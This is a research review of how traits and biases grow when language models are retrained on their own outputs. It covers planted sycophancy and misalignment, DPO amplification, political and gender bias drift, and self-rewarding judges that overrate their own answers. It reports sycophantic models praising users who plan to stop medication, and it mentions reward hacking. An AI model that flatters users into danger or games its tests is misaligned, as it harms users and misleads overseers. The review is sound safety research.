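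### Planting and measuring a trait

Two of the seven traits, sycophancy and misalignment, are long-standing worries in AI safety. The misaligned model gives reckless advice, such as investing an entire work bonus in one start-up. The other five are hopelessness, misanthropy, "lucky" (superstitious optimism), "bliss" (a mystical, gushing tone) and "NVIDIA bear" (pessimism about the chipmaker's shares).

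For SFT, the researchers used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, two open models that already follow instructions, and ran this loop:

1. They finetuned the original model on a small set of model-written examples that showed the trait strongly. The result was the seed model.
2. They gave the seed model open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, and collected its answers.
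3. They finetuned a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, then had the new model answer the next batch of questions.

The loop has no grading step, so it is close to pure copying. Because some traits take more examples to plant than others, the researchers searched for the smallest number of seed examples that pushed each model's score for each trait past each of five thresholds: 5, 20, 40, 60 and 80. They also varied how many answers each later model trained on.

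GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored each trait by rating answers to 12 questions on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability GPT-4o-mini gave it. If it put 40 per cent on a rating of 75, 30 per cent on 80 and 20 per cent on 70, the score was about 75.6. A single spike in round four or later is enough to meet the 15-point rule for amplification, which makes growth easier to find. But a lineage whose seed model scores above 85 can't qualify, because the scale stops at 100.

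### Copying rarely strengthened a trait

The lucky trait grew in Qwen3-4B with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per round, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by round six. Two more examples of a trait seem unlikely to stop it from growing, so the difference probably came from chance in individual training runs.

Hopelessness scores varied even more. The original Qwen model scored about 2. Lineages that began with 14, 16 or 20 seed examples reached scores ranging from 83 to at least 99, while lineages at neighbouring settings fell back to their starting scores.

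Larger datasets made the lineages steadier. When each model trained on 250 or 1,000 answers, bliss stayed about level, and with enough seed examples it lasted for at least 20 rounds. The theory of copying predicts this, since larger samples reduce drift. Roe and colleagues find it reassuring that each generation shows the trait no more strongly than the last, though this is less so if the trait was harmful to begin with, because nothing in the training loop removes it.

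The researchers also ran the loop on free-form documents, their stand-in for web text. Each model continued neutral openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition", and a fresh copy of the original model trained on the results. They tested four models of between 1 and 32 billion parameters and the three traits that made sense in documents. Only 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA bear (pessimism about the company) and two for misalignment. In Qwen3-32B, both bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round, but stayed level or faded with 50. The researchers had thought the NVIDIA trait too narrow to survive many rounds. Its result is less certain because the judge also gave credit for general caution.

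In both kinds of copying, traits mostly grew when a model learned from a few dozen texts. Developers train on far more, so they are unlikely to cause this kind of growth by accident.

### Repeating the runs that grew

The researchers next repeated SFT settings in which a trait had grown, using new random seeds. Half of these reruns used the original seed model, and the other half used a new one trained on the same number of examples.

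| Trait | Grew again, same seed model | Grew again, new seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continual training | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss, constant learning rate | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Bliss, falling learning rate | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NVIDIA bear | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

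Only one of the 170 replication attempts succeeded, partly because many of the new seed models never acquired the trait. For hopelessness, the seed model reached the 5-point threshold with 14 seed examples, reached the 40-point threshold with 16, and passed 80 points with 18. Because the trait's strength depended so sharply on the number of examples, a new random seed often left the model at its ordinary level, with nothing to amplify. The low success rate therefore reflects how hard it is to plant a trait with so few examples, as well as how rarely a planted trait grows.

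The reruns with the same seed model are more informative. The lucky trait grew in none of them, so its original increase was probably a fluke. (The paper is inconsistent about this. Its main results highlight three cases, but an appendix says that neither lucky nor bliss showed sustained growth under SFT.) Hopelessness grew again in most reruns, which suggests that something about those seed models made growth likely. Hopelessness accounts for 36 of the 43 successes.

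### Why preference training pushed traits upward

The DPO experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and four of the traits. The seed round had 100 pairs, each with a trait-heavy example as the chosen response and the original model's response as the rejected one. Each later round continued training from the latest weights on 40 to 160 new pairs, with chosen responses from the latest model and rejected responses from the original. This setup simulates a company that keeps updating a model while its users consistently prefer the newest version.

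The lucky trait grew in every run that used at least 80 pairs per round, and in some runs it became extreme. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy moderately, and misalignment hardly at all. The seed models had scored about the same as the original model, so repeated training had amplified a tendency too slight for the judge to detect at first.

The DPO loss shows why. For one pair of responses, it is

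loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ] )

Here π(y) is the probability of response y under the model being trained, and π_ref(y) is its probability under a fixed reference copy. The chosen response is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. Training reduces the loss by raising the ratio of π(y⁺) to π(y⁻) relative to the same ratio under the reference.

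Suppose the latest model is slightly more superstitious than the original. Superstition is then one of the features that separate chosen from rejected answers, so training increases it. The updated model writes the next set of chosen answers, which differ even more from the original model's. In the selection equation, the judge's preference stays fixed, but here the difference that training rewards grows with every round. The reference copy also changes each round because it is always the previous model, so the penalty limits how far the model moves in one round but not in total.

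Nobody in this experiment judged whether superstition was desirable. Training would have encouraged any lasting difference between the latest model and the original in the same way. The experiment therefore shows what happens if preferences always favour the newest model, but it didn't test whether real users' preferences do.

SFT does not push a model past its examples, because a model that copies them perfectly ends up at their level. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference with bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings over two taught the model to add more headings, which raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. When both answers in a DPO pair had three headings,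 the average barely changed.

Roe and colleagues tested whether the rejected answers had to come from the original model by taking them from the model two generations back instead. The lucky trait still grew reliably. A small difference between recent versions was enough to make it grow, even when their trait scores were nearly the same.

They also checked whether continual training alone could explain the growth. In SFT on hopelessness, the trait soared in some lineages and collapsed in others, and the split was much the same whether training continued from the last model's weights or restarted. Continually training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on its own documents produced no significant amplification. These comparisons cover fewer traits and settings than the main experiments, but they suggest that the reliable growth under DPO needed both a contrast between better and worse answers and weights that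 carried over.

### Restarting from the original model

When each DPO round restarted from the original model, most of the growth disappeared. Scores for lucky and misanthropy did not rise significantly above the original model's, except when a constant learning rate was combined with a large dataset of up to 600 pairs per round. Even then, the scores stopped rising after the second round. Six hundred pairs is as much data as five continual rounds of 120, so the amount of training doesn't explain why the traits grew in the continual lineages.

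This is good evidence for restarting as a defence, but the protection probably depends on keeping each round short. If a round trained all the way to the lowest possible DPO loss, the next model would be

pⱼ(y) ∝ p_ref(y) · [pⱼ₋₁(y)/p₀(y)]^(1/β)

where p₀ is the original model and pⱼ₋₁ is the latest one. The ratio in brackets is high for responses typical of the latest model and low for those typical of the original. Under restarted training, p_ref is p₀. The experiments used values of β between 0.025 and 0.4, so the exponent was always at least 2.5. At that exponent, a trait whose odds are 1.2 times the original model's would reach about 1.6 times after one round, 3.1 times after two and 17 times after three, despite the restarts. The real rounds moved the models much less than this. A developer who restarts but trains much harder each time can't assume the same protection.

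Restarting each round need not reduce ability much. *LLM2LLM* (2024) reports that finetuning from scratch each round beat continual finetuning by up to 9 per cent in accuracy, and attributes the gap to continual finetuning overfitting to a small dataset. In *Interactive Evolution* (2024), restarting from LLaMA-2-Chat each round raised the average score on agent, mathematics and logic tasks from 53.3 to 58.7. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) found that a model trained from an already finetuned checkpoint reached 96 per cent of the performance of one trained from the base model.

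None of these studies measured unwanted traits, and all of them concern repeated finetuning on particular tasks. Restarting is harder with preference training. *Interactive Evolution* points out that reinforcement learning methods hold the model near a reference in each round, so they must continue from the last checkpoint to keep improving. *Diving into Self-Evolving Training for Multimodal Reasoning* (2024) proposes carrying over the optimizer's internal state and the learning-rate schedule too. A company that restarted would lose any improvement that wasn't passed on through its new data. Roe and colleagues suggest the milder measure of limiting how many DPO rounds build on one another. They also propose mixing in SFT on a fixed, curated dataset, but haven't tested it.

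### Does a growing trait give itself away?

In many of the lineages where a trait grew, the model also stopped making sense. The lucky model reached nearly the maximum score under SFT but produced little except emojis. Hopeless versions of Llama repeated "I'm sorry, I'm sorry", and misaligned models trained on documents wrote short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues see this trade-off as a natural defence, because a developer would notice that such a model was useless and wouldn't release it.

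The trade-off between trait growth and coherence may result more from tiny datasets than from strong traits. If a model learns from 30 answers and a few of them repeat a phrase, that phrase makes up a large part of its training. Small samples could therefore cause both the growth and the loss of coherence. If so, a trait that grew for another reason might not make the writing less coherent.

Sycophancy is already an exception. The amplified models fell into a formula of praise, "You're not just X, you're Y", but their answers remained fluent on the surface. When users planned to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils, the models called this "incredibly brave" and never advised against it. These answers could easily pass a check that looked only at coherence.

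Continual DPO also avoids much of the trade-off. The judge's coherence scores stayed fairly high in most runs while the traits grew. The estimated number of plausible next words the model was choosing among rose along with the lucky trait, whereas it would fall in a collapsing model. A likely reason is that the traits grew from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers, which did not depend on losing variety. The peak learning rate was also one-fifteenth of that used in SFT.

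The DPO models did change in other ways. In the example the researchers examined closely, sentences became much shorter by round four. The three lucky runs that combined large datasets with weak penalties became incoherent. An auditor who tracked sentence length might have caught the change, though short sentences are much less obvious than a page of emojis.

### Sycophancy and misalignment

The two traits of most concern for safety behaved differently. Before any planting, the models already scored between 20 and 23 for sycophancy. Under SFT, sycophancy grew strongly in Qwen3-4B with 18 or 26 seed examples, and stayed high through round six in the Llama model with 16 or 18. All five reruns in which it grew again came from one setting, which was rerun ten times. The most important gap in the experiment is probably that the paper reports no DPO runs for sycophancy, even though its discussion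 names the trait as a natural candidate for growth when users choose which answers they prefer.

Misalignment, seeded with risky financial advice, grew less. The SFT runs showed no sustained growth, and only two of the 12 document runs that showed amplification were for misalignment. Under continual DPO, the misalignment score rose only slightly. Roe and colleagues think that more training data or more aggressive settings might have produced a larger rise.

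### How far the results reach

The experiments used only the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, and no one has run the test on a frontier model. The reliable growth under DPO comes from a single model with 4 billion parameters. None of the lineages used reinforcement learning, and twelve single-turn questions can't cover every way a trait might appear.

In other respects the conditions favoured growth, because the seed examples were extreme and no human text diluted the generated data. The researchers chose this design because they had seen no amplification in more realistic versions. The negative results for copying are therefore stronger evidence than the small scale alone would suggest, but they provide little reassurance about preference training, where growth comes from comparing answers.

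Later work mostly agrees about copying. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, 2026) followed a planted preference for owls through ten restarted generations and found that it faded slowly. Africa and Mani (*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, 2026) studied only one round of further training, but covered 108 models that they had finetuned to misbehave. The models produced their own training answers, for instance by picking the most confident of three attempts or revising a draft. Unlike the Chicago team's reruns, this analysis excluded models in which the planting had failed.

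Some planted traits fell more often than others. Sycophancy fell in only 25 per cent of runs. Reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task, fell in 63 per cent. Emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that follows finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples, fell in 72 per cent.

Africa and Mani also trained models on their single most likely answer, without any choosing or revising. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 percentage points, whereas it rose by 4.2 points when the model picked its most confident answer and by 7.8 points when it revised a draft. This supports the distinction between copying and selection, although the difference from plain copying was statistically clear for only one of the methods. The effect also depended on the starting model. Among Llama 3.1 models, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions and hardly changed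 in the instruction-tuned ones.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It* (Liu, 2026). Liu continually finetuned five small models on their own text, without planting a trait or grading any output. Over ten rounds, GPT-2's use of hedging words such as "perhaps" rose by 44 per cent, and connectives such as "however" more than doubled, while question marks fell by 92 per cent. Finetuning on human text did not produce the same pattern. These are relative changes in word frequency, so they can't be compared directly with a 15-point rise on a judge's scale. The largest model also had only 2.8 billion parameters. But the results show that some habits can grow steadily when a model is repeatedly finetuned on its own text, even without grading.

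## Do social, political and stylistic biases grow without being planted?

Most of the traits that Roe and colleagues planted were absent from their starting models. But models already pick up job stereotypes, political slants and stylistic habits such as frequent use of "however" in pretraining. These biases can grow even when nobody grades the outputs, though usually by modest amounts. Part of the growth comes from the loss of rare content. If a model writes few left-leaning articles and then stops writing them, right-leaning articles make up a larger share of its output even if nothing has pushed the model to the right.

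### Gender and occupation

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*) ran the most direct test of a social bias. They trained one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written professional biographies labelled with each person's gender and occupation, with equal numbers from 28 professions. They then ran five rounds of training on biographies the model had generated, using both continual and restarted training.

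They also generated the biographies in two ways. In one, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so about half of the training text was still human-written. In the other, they gave it three human examples and it wrote a whole biography, so generated text replaced all the human data.

To measure bias, the researchers showed the model human biographies and had it choose between the person's real profession and a fixed alternative, such as physician for a nurse. For each profession, they subtracted the model's accuracy on women from its accuracy on men. The gap in the table is the root mean square of those 28 differences, in percentage points. The last column gives the final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25. All the lineages started at 42.1.

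| Training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Final MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only (control) | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – | 34.6 |
| Continual, half human text | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| Continual, all generated | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 24.6 |
| Restarted, half human text | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1 |
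| Restarted, all generated | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness worsens before general ability does. The first round supports this, since the gap widened by 2.7 to 4.3 points while MMLU fell by at most 1.6. The evidence is weaker for later rounds. In the continual lineage with half human text, the largest jump in the gap came in round 4, when MMLU had already dropped to 33.8. In the continual lineage with only generated text, the gap returned almost to its starting level as MMLU fell to chance.

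The control model's MMLU score fell by 7.6 points although it never trained on generated text, so much of the general decline probably came from training repeatedly on nothing but biographies. The gap between men and women did not widen in the control, which suggests that the generated text caused that change.

The calculation squares each difference, so the gap can widen even if professions move in random directions. Individual professions do show some movement towards stereotypes. In the continual lineage with half human text, attorneys and nurses account for about two-thirds of the increase in the squared gap. The model was 9 points less accurate on male nurses than on female nurses at the start, and 43 points less accurate at the end. For attorneys, whose fixed alternative was paralegal, the model's accuracy advantage for men grew from 21 to 49 points.

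The result for nurses could reflect a loss of rare content, since only about 9 per cent of the nurses in the test data are men. Female attorneys are much less rare, so this explanation fits them poorly. But the attorney gap ended near 50 points in only one other lineage, and it shrank to 12 points in a third and almost to zero in the fourth. Some changes didn't follow an obvious stereotype. In the continual lineage with half human text, the model became much worse at recognising male filmmakers than female ones.

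Other measures of bias gave mixed results. In the same lineage, a score for how unevenly the model treats gendered stereotypes doubled, from 0.51 to 1.02. But on a separate test, the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotypical version fell slightly, from 57.8 to 55.6 per cent. The model also predicted women's biographies more easily than men's, and this gap grew over the rounds, but it grew almost as much in the human-text control. Proskurina and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated runs, so it's hard to tell how much of the change between rounds is due to chance.

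### Political slant

In an early study of political bias, *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, on 1,518 American news articles divided equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then rewrote each article in blocks of 64 tokens, using the article's title and successive passages as prompts. The next generation trained only on these rewritten articles, and the researchers repeated this process for ten generations. A separate classifier, trained on human journalism, labelled the slant of each article.

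Before this training, 47 per cent of the articles GPT-2 produced were already right-leaning and only about 5 per cent were left-leaning. After training on the balanced human articles, the right-leaning share was 53.7 per cent, and it rose to 67.6 per cent at generation 6 before levelling off. Centrist articles stayed at about 35 per cent throughout, so the increase must have come almost entirely from the disappearance of left-leaning articles, which were already the rarest kind. Loss of rare content therefore explains much of the change, but it doesn't explain why only the right-leaning share grew.

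The method of generating text probably contributed. Wang and colleagues used deterministic decoding, and Taori and Hashimoto had shown that a model that always gives its most likely continuation can turn a small majority into a large one. The articles also repeated whole sentences even in the first generation and were largely incoherent by the tenth, so a classifier trained on ordinary journalism may not label them reliably.

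Keeping a random 10 per cent of the real articles in each round reduced the right-leaning share at generation 10 to 41.9 per cent, and keeping all earlier training data reduced it to 42.7 per cent. In October 2024, Wang and colleagues concluded that both methods controlled bias and model collapse. By December 2025, when the paper appeared at a conference, they had concluded that bias could grow even when the model didn't collapse.

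The evidence for the later conclusion comes largely from a second experiment, in which all the human articles were centrist. The share of centrist output rose from 72.9 to 88.2 per cent, even though the researchers kept 10 per cent of the real articles. The model's output became more slanted relative to American news as a whole, but it was moving closer to the human articles rather than exaggerating their slant.

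Wang and colleagues also claim that different neurons drive bias growth and quality loss. They compared 66 versions of GPT-2 and tested whether changes in the weights of each of 9,216 neurons correlated with changes in bias or text quality. They linked 3,243 neurons to bias and 1,033 to quality, with 389 in both groups. That overlap is close to the 363 or so expected if the groups were unrelated, which fits the idea that the two problems are largely separate. But correlations alone can't show that these neurons cause either problem.

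Repeating the analysis with neuron activations gave positive results for 3,062 neurons for bias and only two for text quality. Wang and colleagues treat this contrast as particularly strong evidence, but 9,216 tests at a 5 per cent threshold should produce about 460 positive results by chance alone. A count of two suggests that the test did not work as expected for text quality.

*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic design that kept adding human text to the training data. In each of 20 generations, the researchers took a fresh base model, chosen from four with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and trained it on posts sampled from a growing pool. They then added the model's own posts to the pool, along with new human ones. With Twitter posts, quality and diversity barely changed when one-sixteenth of each new batch was synthetic. Both fell further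 as the synthetic share rose, but the decline levelled off once that share reached about half.

To find out why generated text degraded less with some human datasets than with others, the researchers ran 1,600 such lineages on 800 subsets of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. The generated text tended to lose more quality and diversity when the subset had a varied vocabulary. It lost less of both when the subset was better written, and generally degraded less when the subset covered a wider range of meanings. When models trained on all three kinds of text together, the properties of one kind rarely affected what happened to another, with only three of 21 statistically significant relationships crossing between kinds. A model's tweets could therefore drift while its encyclopedia entries stayed much the same.

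To study political bias, Kovač and colleagues used tweets by United States senators and varied the proportion that came from the left in five steps, from none to all. A larger language model rated the slant of the generated tweets. Lineages that started at either extreme became more moderate. Those that started moderately left moved further left, while those that started moderately right ended up left of centre.

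Much of this movement came from neutral tweets replacing extreme ones, which is a loss of rare or distinctive content. When the researchers excluded the neutral tweets, the leftward tendency became clearer, so the models also shifted politically, in the opposite direction to GPT-2. Repeated training therefore has no built-in political direction, and the outcome depends on the model, the human data and probably the decoding method.

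### Writing style

Changes in style are easier to count than changes in political slant. Liu's study of self-training covered eleven generations, including the original model, with generated text replacing all the human data. The study tracked 17 features of language, grouped by how many nested grammatical relationships each requires. Words such as "however" and "perhaps" require none, because a writer can insert them almost anywhere. Passives and questions require about two, and the subjunctive requires three.

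This table gives the average change in each group's frequency for the four models with published group averages.

| Model | No nesting | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | +25% | −10% | −47% | −53% |
| Pythia-410M | +252% | +79% | +25% | −71% |
| Pythia-1.4B | +200% | +50% | +131% | −44% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +345% | +51% | −3% | +4% |

Liu's summary that surface markers grow while deep syntax dies fits GPT-2 well. But in the largest model, the more complex structures mostly survived while simple markers multiplied. The high two-level average for Pythia-1.4B comes from brackets, which increased by 723 per cent when the model began imitating web forums, and without them the average is 12 per cent.

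A feature's starting frequency only weakly predicted its later change, which suggests that the process does more than remove rare content. Across all five models, the rank correlation with later change was 0.23 for starting frequency and 0.54 for grammatical complexity. In GPT-2, for example, regular past-tense verbs rose by 80 per cent while irregular ones fell by 52 per cent, although Liu describes the two as equally frequent at the start.

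Exclamation marks do not fit the theory, because they need no nesting but still fell by 99 per cent in GPT-2. Liu attributes this to their being too rare at the start to gain from the loop. But hedging words were about as rare, at 1.2 per thousand tokens compared with 1.0 for exclamation marks, and they increased. A change of genre seems a more likely cause, because all 32 prompts were plain statements and the output drifted towards essays.

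The growth also depended on the decoding settings. In the main runs, the software excluded unlikely words and penalised repetition. When Liu sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities for five generations, the simple markers fell by about 11 per cent instead of growing, and the two-level structures fell by 26.5 per cent. The repetition penalty may also help explain an odd result in the main GPT-2 run, where the number of different words per 100 rose from 89 to 98. A developer who checked only vocabulary would have concluded that the writing had become richer.

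Two checks give reason for caution about any single figure. In three shorter GPT-2 runs with new random seeds, the correlation between complexity and decline was between 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.42 at the same stage of the main run. In a control run on human text, complexity did not predict which features changed, but one feature still grew by almost 5 per cent per generation. That compounds to nearly 60 per cent over ten generations, more than the 44 per cent rise in hedging words under self-training. The ordering by complexity across several models is therefore better evidence than the rise of any one habit.

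### Models that learn from each other

Web data used to train a new model is likely to include text from many models besides its own predecessors. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, trained two or three models, each on a different speciality, such as science questions or school mathematics. They then repeatedly trained the models on a mix of their original data and text that all of them had generated.

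Two 1-billion-parameter Llama models, one of them specialised in mathematics, trained on equal parts original and generated data. Each became better at predicting text in the other's speciality and barely changed in its own. Their outputs also became more alike. The average similarity of their answers to science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88 over 15 generations, whereas it fell slightly when they trained only on human text. Without any original data, the mathematics model became clearly worse at its own speciality.

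Vu and colleagues' results suggest how a social bias might spread, although they did not measure one. If one model flattered its users in 60 per cent of replies and another in 10 per cent, and both learned to copy an equal mixture of their outputs perfectly, both would then flatter in 35 per cent. An auditor who checked only the second model would see its flattery more than triple, even though the average across the two models had not changed. In real training the models may not end up at the average, since one might produce more text or learn some habits more easily.

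### Why planted traits can fade while existing biases grow

These findings are consistent with the failure of most planted traits to grow, partly because restarting each generation from the original model pulls it back towards that model's tendencies. This weakens a foreign trait but restores an existing bias. Experiments on iterated learning support this account. Guo and colleagues started some lineages from artificially regular text, and sentence structure followed the same rise and fall as in lineages that started from ordinary text.

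In the experiment with senators' tweets, strong slants to the left or right faded, as most planted traits did, while a mild slant in the direction the models already favoured became stronger. Testing only strong slants would have suggested that political bias shrinks.

The studies also use different standards for growth. GPT-2's right-leaning share rose by 13.9 points and the occupational gap by at most 7.2 points, so neither would meet Roe and colleagues' 15-point threshold. GPT-2 initially used connectives such as "however" fewer than two times per thousand tokens, and a judge rating whole answers might not notice if that rate doubled. Smaller changes can still matter, particularly if a company uses the model to sort job applications.

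Some of the apparent growth also happened in a single step. In the restarted lineage with half human text, the occupational gap widened by 4.3 points in the first round and by only 0.4 points more over the next four. Planted traits levelled off similarly when Roe and colleagues used larger datasets. The restarted lineage with only generated text is harder to reconcile with their results, because its gap kept widening until the fourth round. Repeating that lineage with several random seeds would show whether the later increase was real.

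## What happens when a model grades its own answers?

In self-rewarding training, a language model writes answers and scores them, and its scores determine which answers it learns from. Even a fixed judge can make a trait spread by favouring it in every round. Here the judge changes too, because the same model writes and scores the answers, and each round of training alters its weights. Models that start as fairly accurate judges have improved over a few rounds, while less accurate ones have sometimes become much worse.

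### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced the method with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They first finetuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. Then they ran this loop:

1. A language model wrote new prompts by the Self-Instruct method. In the main runs this was a separate, fixed model, although the researchers showed that the model in training could do it too.
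2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each answer out of five, using a written rubric that added points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It did this three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became the chosen and rejected responses in a DPO pair. If the scores were equal, the researchers discarded the pair.
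5. They trained the model on these pairs, continuing from its latest weights. The new model wrote and scored the next batch of answers.

The table starts with the model that had only the initial finetuning. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's. The last column gives the share of answer pairs that the model ranked in the same order as people did.

| Model | Win rate | Average answer length | Agreement with people |
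|---|---|---|---|
| Initial finetuning | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| After one self-rewarding round | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After two self-rewarding rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The researchers also preferred the later models in blind comparisons on 50 prompts, so GPT-4's ratings aren't the only evidence of improvement. But the answers more than doubled in length, and evaluators tend to rate longer answers more highly. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the improvement. They tested only one model and did no safety evaluation.

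Adding high-scoring answers to the training data without any rejected ones did not help. The method depended on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers, which also increased the planted traits in Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments.

### How a judging error becomes a trait

Suppose a model scores long answers slightly too highly. Long answers then appear more often among the chosen responses, DPO trains the model to write longer answers, and the next batch is longer even before selection. The selection equation describes this growth when the judge is fixed, but in a self-rewarding model the size of the judge's error can also change.

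In the earlier worked example, a constant reward advantage of 0.5 raised the share of flattering replies from 10 to 58 per cent in five rounds. If that advantage grew by a fifth each round, the share would reach 82 per cent. Yuan and colleagues tracked how often their judge agreed with people, but not how much it favoured long answers, so their results can't show whether that preference strengthened or merely persisted.

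Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, measured the length bias in the training pairs directly. They replaced the rubric with a reward that they could calculate from two successive models:

r(x, y) = β · [ log π_latest(y | x) − log π_previous(y | x) ]

This implicit reward is high when the last round of DPO made answer y more likely. Any habit that the last round strengthened, intended or not, therefore tends to get extra reward in the next round.

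In the first batch of pairs, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. The researchers added a length penalty that almost eliminated this difference. They tested the penalty on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, using a win rate adjusted for the evaluator's preference for long answers. After one round without the penalty, the adjusted win rate rose only from 12.7 to 13.3 per cent. With the penalty, it reached 18.9 per cent. Doubling the penalty shortened the answers to 876 characters and reduced the win rate to 14.4 per cent.

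The length penalty worked because the researchers already knew to look for length bias. It would not correct a bias that nobody had thought to measure. Pairs scored with Yuan and colleagues' rubric instead of the implicit reward needed no length penalty, so the bias depends on how the model produces its scores.

### Does a model prefer its own writing?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output more than the quality justifies. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a simple win rate can't measure it, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

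Two papers measure self-preference, a model's tendency to overrate its own answers, in different ways. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a medical answer receives from the model that wrote it with the rank the same answer receives from outside judges. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the ratio of how much a judge overrates its own outputs to how much it overrates those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient towards both, which indicates no self-preference.

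Another problem is that a model often judges badly on the same questions it answers badly. If it can't answer a question, it may vote for its own wrong answer simply because it is guessing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with two comparisons per question. The judge chose first between its own inferior answer and a better one, then between that better answer and another model's inferior answer. The paper measured self-preference as how much more often the judge chose its own inferior answers than the other model's.

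Across 16 models and nine datasets, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers 39.1 per cent of the vote, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave comparable answers from other models.

The remaining bias was larger in bigger models. In the Qwen2.5 family, it was about zero with 0.5 billion parameters, 4.9 points with 7 billion and 11.9 points with 32 billion. The largest of these models voted for its own inferior answers less often than the smaller ones, but much more of that voting was real self-preference.

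Researchers also disagree about why models favour their own answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes two accounts: models recognise their own writing, or they favour any text that they find easy to predict. The difference matters for self-rewarding training, where every candidate answer comes from the same model. If the judge adds the same bonus to all its own writing, the bonus does not change which answer scores higher. But a preference for predictable text would favour the model's typical answers over its unusual ones, and repeated training could narrow its style. An equal bonus would still matter if a developer mixed answers from several models and used one of them as the judge.

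### Ten rounds of self-refinement

A judge's scores can drift away from real quality even if the judge itself doesn't change. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Pride and Prejudice* without training any weights. They had language models translate sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. For ten rounds, each model listed the errors in its translation and then rewrote it. A rewrite replaced the previous version only if the model gave it a better score.

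The models scored their own translations from −25 to 0, with 0 for a perfect translation. These scores rose, but an automatic comparison with reference translations showed no matching improvement. A human rater checked 50 Yoruba sentences from the first and last rounds for three of the models and found no measurable gain either. GPT-4 overrated its translations by 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 points after ten rounds. For Google's Gemini, the overrating grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points.

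One sentence was about mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4's translation described healthy rats that had developed diabetes. GPT-4 rewrote the translation twice, changing little except the phrasing and keeping the reversed meaning, then gave the result a perfect score. The human rater gave it −11, the same score as the first attempt.

GPT-4's weights never changed, so it was no worse a judge in round ten than at the start, but the translations were different because the procedure kept the ones it scored most generously. Some of this overrating would occur even if a judge's scores were right on average, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

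In a second test, LLaMA2-7B overrated a single translation by 8.8 points on average, but its favourite out of 32 by 20.9 points. Self-rewarding training also has the model pick its favourite from several candidates, although Xu and colleagues did not train a model on the selected translations.

Refinement did make the text more fluent. It also improved the translations when the feedback came from a separate model that had access to a reference translation. Few real tasks have such a reference, but this suggests that the models could correct errors once something else had identified them accurately.

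### Gains that run out

Chen and colleagues trained for a third round and lost most of what they had gained. The table gives the length-adjusted win rates.

| Model and source of scores | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, implicit reward | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
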